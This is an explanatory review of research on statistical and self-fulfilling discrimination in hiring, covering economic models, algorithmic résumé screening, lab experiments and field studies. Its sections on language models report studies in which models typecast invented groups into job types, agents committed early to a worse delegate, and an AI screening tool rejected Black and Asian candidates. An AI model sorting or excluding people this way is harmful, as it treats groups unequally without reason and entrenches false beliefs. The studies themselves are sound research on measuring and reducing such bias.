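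An outcome in which buyers ignore group membership is also always possible, though it may be unstable. The discriminatory outcome requires that buyers and sellers find each other easily and that the number of buyers is neither too small nor too large. If there are too few buyers, ratings contain little information for either group. Ratings become accurate for both groups when there are very many buyers, so group membership adds almost no information. As technology improves, it could therefore first create this kind of discrimination and then remove it.

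### When old data go stale

In Komiyama and Noda's model, a past hire helps a firm judge new applicants indefinitely. Baek and Makhdoumi assume instead that only recent hires help, because jobs and applicants change and employees leave. Their model extends Phelps's to repeated rounds of hiring. Even when two groups are equally skilled, the test is noisier for a group if the firm hired few of its members in the previous round.

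Suppose 20,000 people apply from each group every year, skill has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the firm hires everyone whose expected skill is above 1. Each group's noise variance in a given year is 1,000 divided by the number of people the firm hired from that group the year before. Group A starts with a noise variance of 3.5 and group B with 4.5.

| Year | Noise variance, A | Share hired, A | Noise variance, B | Share hired, B |
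|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.7% | 4.5 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.3% | 5.3 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.8% | 8.1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 6.5% | 39 | 0% |
| Eventually | 0.4 | 11.6% | no limit | 0% |

If the noise variance starts below about 4, hiring and accuracy improve each other until the firm hires nearly 12% of the group, but if it starts higher, both collapse. For a group with only 10,000 applicants a year, hiring would fall to zero from any starting point, even with the same skills.

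Because old data lose their value, a brief, large intervention can succeed where a long, mild one fails. If the firm hired 200 people a year from B for ten years, the noise variance would stay at 5, and hiring would collapse as soon as the policy ended. Hiring 300 in a single year would reduce the variance to 3.3, and B would recover without further help. In a bandit model, by contrast, firms would learn far more from the longer programme's 2,000 hires than from the 300.

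Baek and Makhdoumi prove that one round of demographic parity, at the hiring rate of a group that has already reached its good outcome, is always enough to bring the other group to a good outcome if one exists for it. If that group still falls back afterwards, no other policy that works by reducing noise would have had a lasting effect. This result is much more favorable to parity than Coate and Loury's, and it depends on applicants not making a hidden decision about training. In an extension, applicants can improve their skills, but the firm sees their effort, as in Hu and Chen's model.

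The result also changes if the groups compete for a fixed number of jobs. When there are few enough jobs, the smaller group's hiring rate ends at zero even if both groups start with the same rate.

Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated a hiring program that refits a regression on ten features each period, using only that period's hires. Each period had 5,000 applicants, and the hiring threshold would have admitted 30% of them under the true formula. After 100 periods, the program was hiring either nobody or between 20% and 25% of applicants in every run. A larger initial dataset made it more likely that hiring would continue. As in Komiyama and Noda's model, the regression pulls its estimates towards zero when data are scarce, and Baek and Makhdoumi identify this as a main cause of hiring falling to zero. Relying on data about other groups when data are scarce might prevent this. In their theoretical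 model, the bad outcome disappears if data about other groups keep the noise below the dividing line.

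## Tests of exploration in résumé screening and language models

In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms can stop hiring from a group after a few unlucky hires because nothing rewards them for learning more about that group. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used real job applications to test whether rewarding exploration changes whom an algorithm selects. Their data cover 88,666 applications made to a large American company between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters there reject about 95% of applicants on the basis of the online application, without meeting them, and only about one interview in ten leads to a hire.

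Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the outcomes of 2,617 people whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each algorithm then chose from nearly 40,000 later applicants, selecting as many people to interview as the recruiters had. The conventional algorithm ranks people by their predicted chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed. The exploring algorithm uses the upper-confidence-bound method, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to this prediction. The bonus is larger for people whose features are rare in the algorithm's data.

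| | All applicants | Chosen by recruiters | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired, or estimated to be hired, if interviewed | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The conventional algorithm also retrained on the results of its own choices. But it seldom chose Black or Hispanic applicants, so it gained little new evidence about them, much like the firms in Komiyama and Noda's model. Women did better under both algorithms than under the recruiters, so their gain did not depend on exploration.

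### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The demographic shares are counts, but the algorithms' hiring rates are estimates because the firm never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

One test looked only at people the firm had interviewed. It ranked them using the exploring algorithm and a model that imitated the recruiters, then compared the top half of each ranking. The firm hired 17% of the people who were only in the algorithm's top half and 6% of those who were only in the imitation model's. This comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, because it leaves out the many applicants they had already rejected, perhaps correctly.

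The figures of 32% and 27% come from reweighting, which uses the results of people who were interviewed to estimate the results of similar people who were not. Suppose 100 applicants have the same profile in the data, the recruiters interviewed five of them, and the firm hired one. The estimate is then that the firm would have hired 20% of the 100 if it had interviewed them all. That is too high if the recruiters chose the best five using information missing from the data. Li and colleagues think this unlikely, because the recruiters saw little that the data omit. For example, the recruiters saw the name of an applicant's university, while the data include only its rank.

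These estimates also rest on few hires. The firm hired only about 200 people in the period when the algorithms were choosing, and fewer than 30 of its hires in all the years covered were Black or Hispanic. The estimate for an algorithm that gives these groups a quarter of the interviews therefore depends heavily on a few people.

The remaining approach uses differences in leniency among recruiters, to whom the firm assigned applicants at random. If recruiters could spot good applicants using information missing from the data, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews. They did not, which supports the assumption behind the reweighting.

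Li and colleagues then studied borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those in the upper half of the exploring algorithm's ranking and 6.3% of those in the lower half. The difference is in the expected direction but within the margin of error. It also cannot confirm the 27% figure, because the algorithm would interview only about the top twentieth of applicants, not the top half. The evidence that the algorithms chose better than the recruiters is fairly good, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

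All of these results measure quality by the firm's hiring decisions. If its interviewers undervalue Black candidates, both algorithms will learn to do the same, as with the biased labels discussed earlier. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 hires. In that small sample, the hires whom recruiters had been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating later.

### How much the exploring algorithm learned

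The study is better evidence about the immediate effect of an exploration bonus than about learning, because the algorithms could retrain only on people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks 50 theatre majors when the firm interviewed only five of them. The algorithm learns from just those five results, so its estimates remain uncertain and it keeps picking theatre majors.

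They found no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months, and the exploring algorithm's share of Black and Hispanic applicants did not fall. In real use the bonuses would shrink faster and that share would come to depend on how well the people interviewed had done, so the 24% may describe only an early stage.

To study learning directly, Li and colleagues ran simulations in which one group's applicants improved until the firm would have hired all of them. When Black applicants were the improving group, the exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the conventional one and eventually chose almost only Black applicants. When a minority group's applicants got worse instead, the exploring algorithm drastically cut that group's share. An exploration bonus therefore gives a group's applicants a chance to show how good they are, but does not guarantee them a number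 of places.

Li and colleagues also gave the conventional algorithm a quota that matched its choices to the mix of applicants, and its estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They attribute the fall to applying the quota to each batch of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong each group's members in that batch were. But the quota moved only about one in six places from one group to another. That shift alone would have lowered the rate only to about 15%, even if the firm would have hired everyone who lost a place and nobody who gained one. The quota must also have changed which people the algorithm chose within each group, so the result may reflect the use of small batches more than the effect of quotas in general.

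When race, ethnicity and gender were hidden from the exploring algorithm, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those it selected fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and estimated quality fell only slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian had added little to an applicant's exploration bonus. Without that information, the algorithm gave more weight to Asian applicants' less common education and work histories.

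The applicants in this study could not respond to the algorithm, because they had applied before it existed. Exploration can correct a false belief, but in Coate and Loury's model employers' low estimate of a group's qualifications is already accurate, so a few trial hires would only confirm it. The estimate would change only if enough employers explored for long enough that workers in the group expected better chances and trained. Li and colleagues leave such market-wide effects open, but add that if all firms explored, competition for the same overlooked candidates could reduce each firm's gain.

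### A hiring game with invented groups

Unlike company records, experiments can rule out real differences between groups. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argued that people can form false stereotypes without prejudice, poor reasoning or biased information. If a first encounter with one group goes well, they have little reason to try other groups that might be just as good. Bai and colleagues showed this with bandit models and two online experiments involving 2,404 adults. A follow-up, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, extended the idea to stereotypes about how friendly and able a group is.

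In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the hiring game from that follow-up. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The player recommends an applicant, immediately learns whether that person succeeded in the job, and earns a point if so. The 20 possible jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

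Wu and colleagues measured how far players sorted the groups into different types of job with a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

Entropy measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread across the four types. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the types, where p is the share of the group's jobs of each type. Entropy is 2 if the jobs are spread evenly and 0 if they are all of one type, so the index runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting). Random choices still score about 0.25 on the index, because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly among the types.

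| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

If each group had one main type of job and the rest of its jobs were spread evenly, the human score would mean that about 77% of a group's jobs were of its main type, and the models' average would mean about 90%.

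When Wu and colleagues asked the models for a single recommendation at a time, with no history, the choices showed almost no pattern across the invented names. Over 40 rounds, the same model sorted the groups differently from one run to the next, which suggests that chance early successes set the pattern. When they used the labels White, Black, Hispanic and Asian with stereotyped jobs, the two models they tested sorted people about as strongly, but much more consistently across runs. In that case, existing associations seemed to matter more than early luck.

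Newer and larger models sorted more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, although newer models usually do better on tests that look for bias in single answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw stronger conclusions from past results. A model that ignored the results and chose at random would also score low, so a low score does not necessarily indicate good exploration. The tested models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the trend may not hold for current ones.

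### Whether the sorting is a mistake

In the main game, every recommendation has a 90% chance of success, so any strategy earns 36 points on average. Sorting therefore does not lower the player's expected score, and repeating a choice that worked is reasonable. But sorting harms the groups, which end up in different jobs for no reason, and makes the player's beliefs less accurate.

When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, the models tried more groups and sorted less, but only two combinations of model and prompt fell below the level of random choice, one of them GPT-4o answering directly. When they then gave GPT-4o more realistic success rates, between 6% and 87% depending on the job, its index rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 with step-by-step reasoning.

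They also tried a version with real differences, in which each group had a 90% chance of success in one type of job and between 75% and 85% in the others. When asked afterwards which group was best at a job, two models were right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. Doubling the game to 80 rounds did not help. But even a player who spread 40 jobs evenly would see each group only two or three times in each type of job, and would identify the best group about a third of the time, rising to about 39% after 80 rounds. The models did worse than that, but much of their error came from having so little evidence.

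The index also would not detect discrimination by total exclusion, as in Komiyama and Noda's model. A player who recommended a Tufa for every job would score 0, because the Tufa would be spread evenly across the types of job and the other groups would have no jobs. The experiment therefore measures how groups come to be typecast.

A stereotype also cannot come true in this game, unlike in Coate and Loury's model, because the Weki never decide whether to train. They have a 90% chance of succeeding as doctors, however rarely anyone hires them for that job. The game shows how a false belief about a group could begin, but not whether the group's response would make it accurate.

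### Which interventions reduced the sorting

Asking models to reason step by step usually reduced the index a little. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, clearly affected only one of the four models tested, and that model still sorted more than people did. The average index was 1.13 when cities for refugees replaced the jobs and 1.26 when camps for conscripts did, with the points dropped in both versions.

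More informative details about individuals lowered the index more. In the refugee version, adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. The models may have partly switched to sorting people by age or education, which the index does not measure.

Telling the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, had mixed results. The most effective change was a variety bonus of 1 / (1 + n) points, where n is the number of people already hired from that group for that type of job. The first hire earns 1 extra point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted the groups by job less than random choice would, and less than people offered the same bonus did, though Gemini still sorted them.

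The bonus directly rewards what the index measures, so this result mainly shows that the models follow a clear incentive. The bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires when groups really differ, as it did when Wu and colleagues matched each group to one type of job at which it was best. An employer would have to know whether the differences were real before deciding to use the bonus, but exploration is supposed to find that out.

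### Newer tests of language-model agents

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested language models on a repeated choice in which one option was better than the other. A language-model agent delegated 50 tasks, one at a time, to either of two other agents. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm tried both and then mostly used the better one. The language models usually settled on one agent within a few rounds and kept using it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse one. The task was delegation, not hiring, but the result suggests that the early commitment in Wu and colleagues' game is not just a harmless response to equal options.

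Results from artificial games can still be misleading. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) had eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups share out points over ten rounds, and found that most of their apparent favouritism arose because they gave up nothing by favouring their own group. The favouritism disappeared when the agents had seen their own group treat everyone equally. Instructions that work in a simple game may also fail in practice. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which anti-bias prompts reduced hiring disparities in simple scenarios but stopped working once the scenarios included realistic detail.

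Stanford (2026) reports that a study of 4 million applications to one AI screening tool found bias against Black and Asian candidates. In some cases the tool rejected the same person from several jobs more often than separate assessments by each company would have. The researchers do not yet know why the tool is biased, and the study did not test exploration. But if many employers rely on the same tool, the people it wrongly rejects may not be hired by any of them, and then no employer would produce the evidence that could correct it.

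## Tests of the theories on human employers and workers

Unlike studies of algorithms, studies of people can test how workers respond to employers. If people whom employers treated worse still invested as much as everyone else, that would be evidence against Coate and Loury's model. Phelps's model would be doubtful if employers still relied on a worker's group after watching that worker for years. Learning the facts about a group should change an employer's decisions if they were based on false beliefs, but not if they were based on dislike of the group. These predictions are hard to check because company records rarely include what workers invested or what employers believed.

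### Laboratory markets with green and purple workers

In a laboratory, researchers can create two groups that are identical. In *Experience-Based Discrimination* (2005), Fryer, Goeree and Holt turned Coate and Loury's model into a classroom game that randomly assigns students to be employers, green workers or purple workers. Workers' investment costs are also random, and employers see each worker's colour and test result.

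Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005), in *Discrimination*, describe sessions in which green workers had an undisclosed cost advantage for the first ten rounds. Investing cost them up to $0.50, while it cost purple workers between $0.50 and $1. After that, everyone's costs ranged from $0 to $1. In every session, green workers invested more during the first ten rounds, and employers hired more of them. In one session, the gap lasted. Purple workers invested much more as soon as their costs fell, but employers took about ten rounds to respond because they never learned whether the people they turned down had invested. Four of the six employers kept using colour in their decisions. In another session, the new costs seemed low to purple workers and high to green workers, and purple workers overtook green workers and stayed ahead.

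Veconlab's *Statistical Discrimination*, an online version of the game, notes that outcomes where colour has no effect are also common in class. The model allows equal treatment too, so these outcomes don't refute it, but they suggest that identical groups don't reliably diverge.

De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, thought the model lacked competition between applicants for the same job, which most labour markets have. They ran two versions of the game with 144 participants over 50 rounds. Each employer saw a single applicant in one version, while a green and a purple worker competed for one job in the other. Investing cost between 0 and 100 points, and getting the job was worth 150. Three-quarters of workers who invested got a high test result, compared with a quarter of those who did not.

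Without competition, employers hired high scorers of the favoured colour only 3.1 percentage points more often than high scorers of the other colour. Some gap was inevitable, since the favoured colour was defined as the one employers hired more often. With competition, the gap was 25.8 points, and 31.6 in the second half of the experiment.

The difference comes from how the employer breaks ties. If an employer thinks both colours are equally likely to have invested and both applicants score high, it may as well choose at random. Investing is then worth about 55 points, so about 55% of each colour invests. But if green workers happen to invest slightly more, the employer does best to choose the green worker in every tie. Investing is then worth 75 points to a green worker and, once green workers have responded, only 28 to a purple one. If 28% of purple workers invest, a purple worker with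 a high score has only a 54% chance of having invested. The employer needs a 60% chance to justify hiring, so in theory it stops hiring purple workers and they stop investing.

In four of the six groups of participants who played with competition, the colour whose workers invested slightly less at the start was at a disadvantage by about round 10 and never recovered. But the disadvantaged workers kept investing at a fairly high rate, contrary to the theory. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to a substantial minority of employers who refused to discriminate even when it would have been profitable. The other employers mostly used colour only to break ties.

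A program that ranks applicants for a single place also decides close cases on tiny differences in predicted quality. If many employers used the same program, there would be no minority of colour-blind employers to make it worthwhile for the lower-ranked group to invest in skills.

### What happened when a hiring subsidy ended

Dianat and colleagues tested whether a temporary policy can permanently undo discrimination. Their 268 participants played a simpler game with no test, in which workers and firms chose at the same time. All participants could see how often workers of each colour had invested and been hired in all earlier rounds. For the first ten rounds, investing cost purple workers so much that they could never profit from it. Costs were equal for the next ten rounds. Firms then received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, and the last rounds had no subsidy.

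When costs were equal, hiring a worker was profitable for a firm only if the worker had at least a two-thirds chance of having invested. A subsidy of 200 tokens lowered the required chance to one half, and a subsidy of 900 made it profitable to hire any purple worker. The table shows the share of green and purple workers that firms hired.

| Stage | 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 200 tokens for 20 rounds |
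|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | 91% green, 14% purple | 90% green, 17% purple | 84% green, 10% purple |
| Equal costs | 89% green, 52% purple | 90% green, 54% purple | 83% green, 63% purple |
| Subsidy in force | 73% green, 70% purple | 72% green, 86% purple | 69% green, 85% purple |
| Subsidy withdrawn | 72% green, 42% purple | 78% green, 52% purple | 71% green, 63% purple |

Ten rounds of subsidy, even a very large one, did not remove the lasting gap left by ten rounds of disadvantage. Dianat and colleagues see some lasting benefit from the longer subsidy, because the gap in hiring fell from 20 points before it to 8 points after it. This is weak evidence, since firms hired 63% of purple workers both before and after the subsidy, and the gap narrowed only because they hired fewer green workers. The share of purple workers who invested also fell, from 75% to 67%.

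Firms' beliefs help explain the relapse. In every round, participants estimated how likely it was that the other player had invested or would hire, and they could earn money for accuracy. Firms' beliefs about purple workers improved only slightly while the subsidy was in force. Under the two shorter policies, those beliefs would have justified hiring without a subsidy in fewer than half of cases. The display of past results may have contributed, since it always included the early rounds, when purple workers had good reason not to invest.

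The game also rules out Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, because a worker who is sure of being hired earns 1,600 tokens by investing and 1,400 otherwise. Dianat and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Nick Feltovich, Lata Gangadharan and Michael Kidd, in which workers sure of a job had little reason to invest. Workers in that experiment invested significantly more after affirmative action ended than while it was in force. Both results are consistent with the theory that a policy's effect depends on whether workers who would be hired anyway still gain from investing.

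Neither laboratory experiment can show which case is more common in real labour markets. Dianat and colleagues cite one field study, by Conrad Miller, that found lasting positive effects of temporary affirmative action. Miller attributes these effects to improvements in employers' hiring practices, which firms in the laboratory could not make.

### Cashiers and biased managers

Employers' beliefs can also affect how well people work after they are hired. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 French grocery stores. A computer set their shifts, so the cashiers worked with different managers on different days and could not choose which ones. The researchers counted the cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names, about 28% of the total, as minority workers.

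The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone sorts words under different pairings. A manager gets a higher bias score for sorting faster when North African names, rather than French names, share a key with words such as "incompetent". By the usual cutoffs, 66% of the managers showed moderate to severe bias.

Biased managers might be worse managers for all cashiers, so Glover and colleagues compared the changes in minority and other cashiers' performance under the same managers. The table shows how much worse minority cashiers did, relative to the others, when the manager's bias was one standard deviation higher.

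| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | +1 percentage point |
| Time at work, compared with schedule | about as scheduled | −3.3 minutes a day |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

Most of these effects are small, except the effect on absence, which matters because cashiers can lose their jobs after more than three absences. Lost time also cost minority cashiers an estimated 2.5% of their pay. The true effects are probably larger, because people's scores on the bias test vary considerably between attempts.

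Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember the biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned faster under managers they remembered. Dislike doesn't seem to be the reason, because minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them, and said these managers gave them less cleaning, which cashiers usually try to avoid. Only half of the cashiers answered the survey, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

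The result supports part of the theory of self-fulfilling discrimination, since a low opinion of a group lowered its members' performance. But Glover and colleagues say that their study cannot assess whether bias discourages people from acquiring skills. A cashier had the same skills on Monday under a biased manager and on Tuesday under an unbiased one, so the difference in her performance cannot come from training she skipped before she was hired.

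There is also some evidence of an effect on hiring. Minority and other cashiers performed about equally well overall, but with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 9% more customers a day than other cashiers. We would expect this if the firm had noticed that minority cashiers underperformed in its stores and compensated by hiring only stronger minority applicants. However, the 9% figure comes from the roughly one working day in ten with mostly unbiased managers, and average performance is only indirect evidence of the standard that the last person hired had to meet.

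A hiring program trained on these stores' records would probably learn to set the same higher standard. The records of absences and scanning speeds are accurate, so a check of the program's predictions would find nothing wrong. Detecting that part of the difference comes from the managers would require data on who supervised each shift. The firm may have little reason to look, because biased managers did not lower the average performance of cashiers overall.

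### Whether employers rely less on groups as they learn

In Phelps's model, an employer should rely less on group averages as it sees more of a person's work. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, tested this prediction with an American survey that followed young men over many years and recorded their wages, schooling and scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Employers see a worker's schooling but not the test score, so a researcher can check whether pay comes to reflect something employers can learn only by watching the person work.

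Suppose that people with a degree have an average ability of 60 and people without one an average of 50, and that pay equals expected ability. A new employer knows only whether a worker has a degree. Later, the employer also considers the worker's record, and gives it more weight as it grows longer.

| Weight on work record | Extra pay for a degree, at equal ability | Extra pay per point of ability, at equal education |
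|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The average pay gap between people with and without a degree stays at 10 throughout, because their average ability differs by 10. Employers' learning is visible only in a comparison that also includes ability. Altonji and Pierret found this pattern. As workers gained experience, their pay depended less on their own education and more on their test scores, their fathers' education and their older siblings' wages, which employers would not normally know. They concluded that employers use education to make guesses about young workers.

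The same reasoning applies to race. Suppose two groups' average productivity differs by 10, perhaps because of unequal schooling. If employers use race accurately to predict productivity, the average pay gap is 10 from the start. If they obey the law and ignore race, new workers start on equal pay, and the gap grows to about 5 and then 9 as employers learn about individuals. *Altonji & Pierret Employer Learning* (2023), a set of slides about the paper, stresses the odd implication that the pay gap can widen because employers did not discriminate at the start.

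Altonji and Pierret found little evidence that employers use race in setting pay, though they attach important caveats. Their study covers wages, not hiring, so the finding hardly affects Coate and Loury's model, in which employers discriminate in assigning jobs. A pay gap that widens with experience could also come from unequal promotion.

The test also assumes that all employers learn the same amount about a worker. If the current employer learns more than its rivals, the results may need to be interpreted differently. *Three Essays on Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2013), a Virginia Tech dissertation, allowed for this possibility using data from the same survey. It reports that employers statistically discriminated by both race and education among workers with only a high school education. For college graduates, it finds that employers could observe most of a worker's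 productivity directly.

The choice of training data therefore matters. A program trained on starting pay in the example would learn that a degree is worth 10 points, but nothing about ability within each group. Pay or performance after several years would be a better guide, though only for people who were hired.

### More schooling at the same test score

Black Americans get more schooling than white Americans with the same test score. This is probably the strongest evidence against a simple version of the investment models, in which people get less training if employers reward their group's training less. Lang and Manove (2009), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, confirmed the schooling gap and looked for its cause.

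Poor schools could explain why Black students get more schooling than white students with the same test scores. If a year of school raised Black students' scores by less, they would need more years to reach any given score. But the gap remained when Lang and Manove controlled for measurable differences in school quality. In many of their comparisons, they also included only people who were too young to have finished school when they took the test, and controlled for how much schooling these people already had.

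Their own explanation is that employers who find it harder to judge Black applicants directly rely more on their education, which makes it worth more to those applicants as a signal. In the model, a student stays in school until

gain in productivity + (1 − weight on direct evidence) × gain from seeming more able = discount rate

Both gains are for one more year of school, and the discount rate is the return that makes it worth postponing a wage for a year. Suppose the discount rate is 8%, and an extra year makes someone seem able enough to produce 10% more. If employers give direct evidence a weight of 0.8 for white applicants, the signal adds 2%, so white students stay until another year raises their productivity by only 6%. If the weight is 0.5 for Black applicants, the signal adds 5%, and Black students stay until another year raises their productivity by only 3%. Because each year adds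 less than the one before, Black students stay longer. (The full model also lets the gain from seeming more able depend on how much schooling everyone else gets.)

Lang and Manove assume that employers can judge highly educated people of both races equally well. Their model then predicts that Black people will get more schooling than white people of the same ability, mainly when that ability is near average. This held for men, but Black women had more education than white women at every level of ability except the lowest.

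The model also implies that most Black men should earn more than white men with the same test score, because they have more schooling, but this prediction failed. Derek Neal and William Johnson had earlier found that the racial wage gap shrank greatly, and sometimes disappeared, when they compared men with equal test scores, and they concluded that labour-market discrimination did not account for it. Lang and Manove reply that the Black men in that comparison were not paid for their additional schooling. When Lang and Manove compared men with the same score and the same education, a substantial gap reappeared. They leave open whether it reflects discrimination or something missing from the data.

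The schooling evidence does not refute Coate and Loury's model, in which workers make investments that employers cannot see. People could respond to a noisy test by getting more certificates and putting less effort into skills that no certificate records. But if the theory is consistent with both more schooling and less, figures on schooling alone cannot test it. The figures do suggest a problem for a program that treats a year of school as the same evidence about everyone, since students in the two groups may have had different reasons to stay in school.

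### Telling false beliefs from accurate ones and from dislike

Many field experiments show that employers treat groups differently, but not why they do. Anderson and colleagues describe one in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers matched résumés and estimated that those with white-sounding names had a response rate 50% higher than those with Black-sounding names. The employers might have disliked Black applicants, or held true or false beliefs about them. Anderson and colleagues add that some of the names may have suggested social class as well as race.

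Data on how hired people turn out can narrow the possible explanations. In the variant of the first section's example where 70 in 100 applicants from each group are qualified, the prejudiced employer and the mistaken one both accept high and middle scorers from A but only high scorers from B. Of the people they hire, 86% from A and 93% from B are qualified. If the mistaken employer had been right that only 30 in 100 applicants from B were qualified, the figure for B would have been 72%. The outcomes therefore count against accurate statistical discrimination, but they can't show whether the employer is prejudiced or mistaken.

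A researcher also needs to know what employers believe. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, who proposed the category of inaccurate statistical discrimination, ran an online experiment to show how to distinguish it from the accurate kind. In the example, a researcher could ask both employers about group B and then see whether learning the true rate changes their decisions. A prejudiced employer may claim a low opinion of the group to justify its choices, but Dianat and colleagues paid for accurate answers, which makes such a claim costly. Firms in their experiment that acted against their own stated beliefs did not favour green workers, so the researchers had no sign that participants had come to dislike purple ones.

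Experiments can also isolate dislike by removing any reason for beliefs to matter. Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy had Jewish students in Israel play a trust game. One player could send money to another, the experimenters increased the amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. Players sent less to men whose names suggested Eastern rather than Ashkenazi origin. When players instead divided money and the recipient had no decision to make, ethnic origin had no systematic effect. Players therefore seemed to distrust these men rather than dislike them. To find out whether the distrust was justified, a researcher would also need to compare how much each group returned.

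False beliefs can arise even when people have seen plenty of evidence. In an experiment by Douglas Davis, also described in Anderson and colleagues' survey, participants watched draws from two populations that were identical except in size, with about 80% of the draws coming from the larger one. When participants could choose, they took about 60% of their draws from the larger population, though this result was only weakly significant. The share was about 70% when they had a list of the best draw from each earlier round. The best draw in a larger sample is usually better, so people who remember the best draws will overrate the group they see more often.

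*Experience-Based Discrimination*, a later paper with the same title as the classroom study, treats prejudice as a false belief that lasts because employers learn only from the people they hire. Hiring patterns that look like dislike could then come from a mistake that better information would correct.

Aislinn Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg (2019) identified false beliefs by measuring how discrimination changed with reputation. They posted on an online mathematics forum, where users rate each other's contributions, from accounts that differed in gender and in past ratings. When the accounts had no history, women's posts were rated lower than men's. After a run of good ratings, women's posts were rated higher than men's. Dianat and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that biased beliefs caused the discrimination.

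The hiring test from the first section shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose half of all men and half of all women write good posts, but early readers underrate women. They approve men who make a high or middle impression, but only women who make a high one. An approved man then has a 73% chance of being good and an approved woman 86%, because she passed a stricter test. A later reader who knows about the double standard will prefer the woman. If only 30% of women were good, against 70% of men, and readers knew it, the figures would be 72% for an approved woman and 86% for an approved man, so a later reader would still prefer the man. Inferring false beliefs from a reversal still depends on how readers interpret earlier ratings, which the experimenters had to model.

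A program trained on newcomers' ratings would learn the early readers' mistake. A program that used reputation but ignored gender would make a different error, because it would treat an approved woman and an approved man as equally promising. In the example with equal groups, it would give both about a 78% chance of being good, which is too low for the woman and too high for the man.
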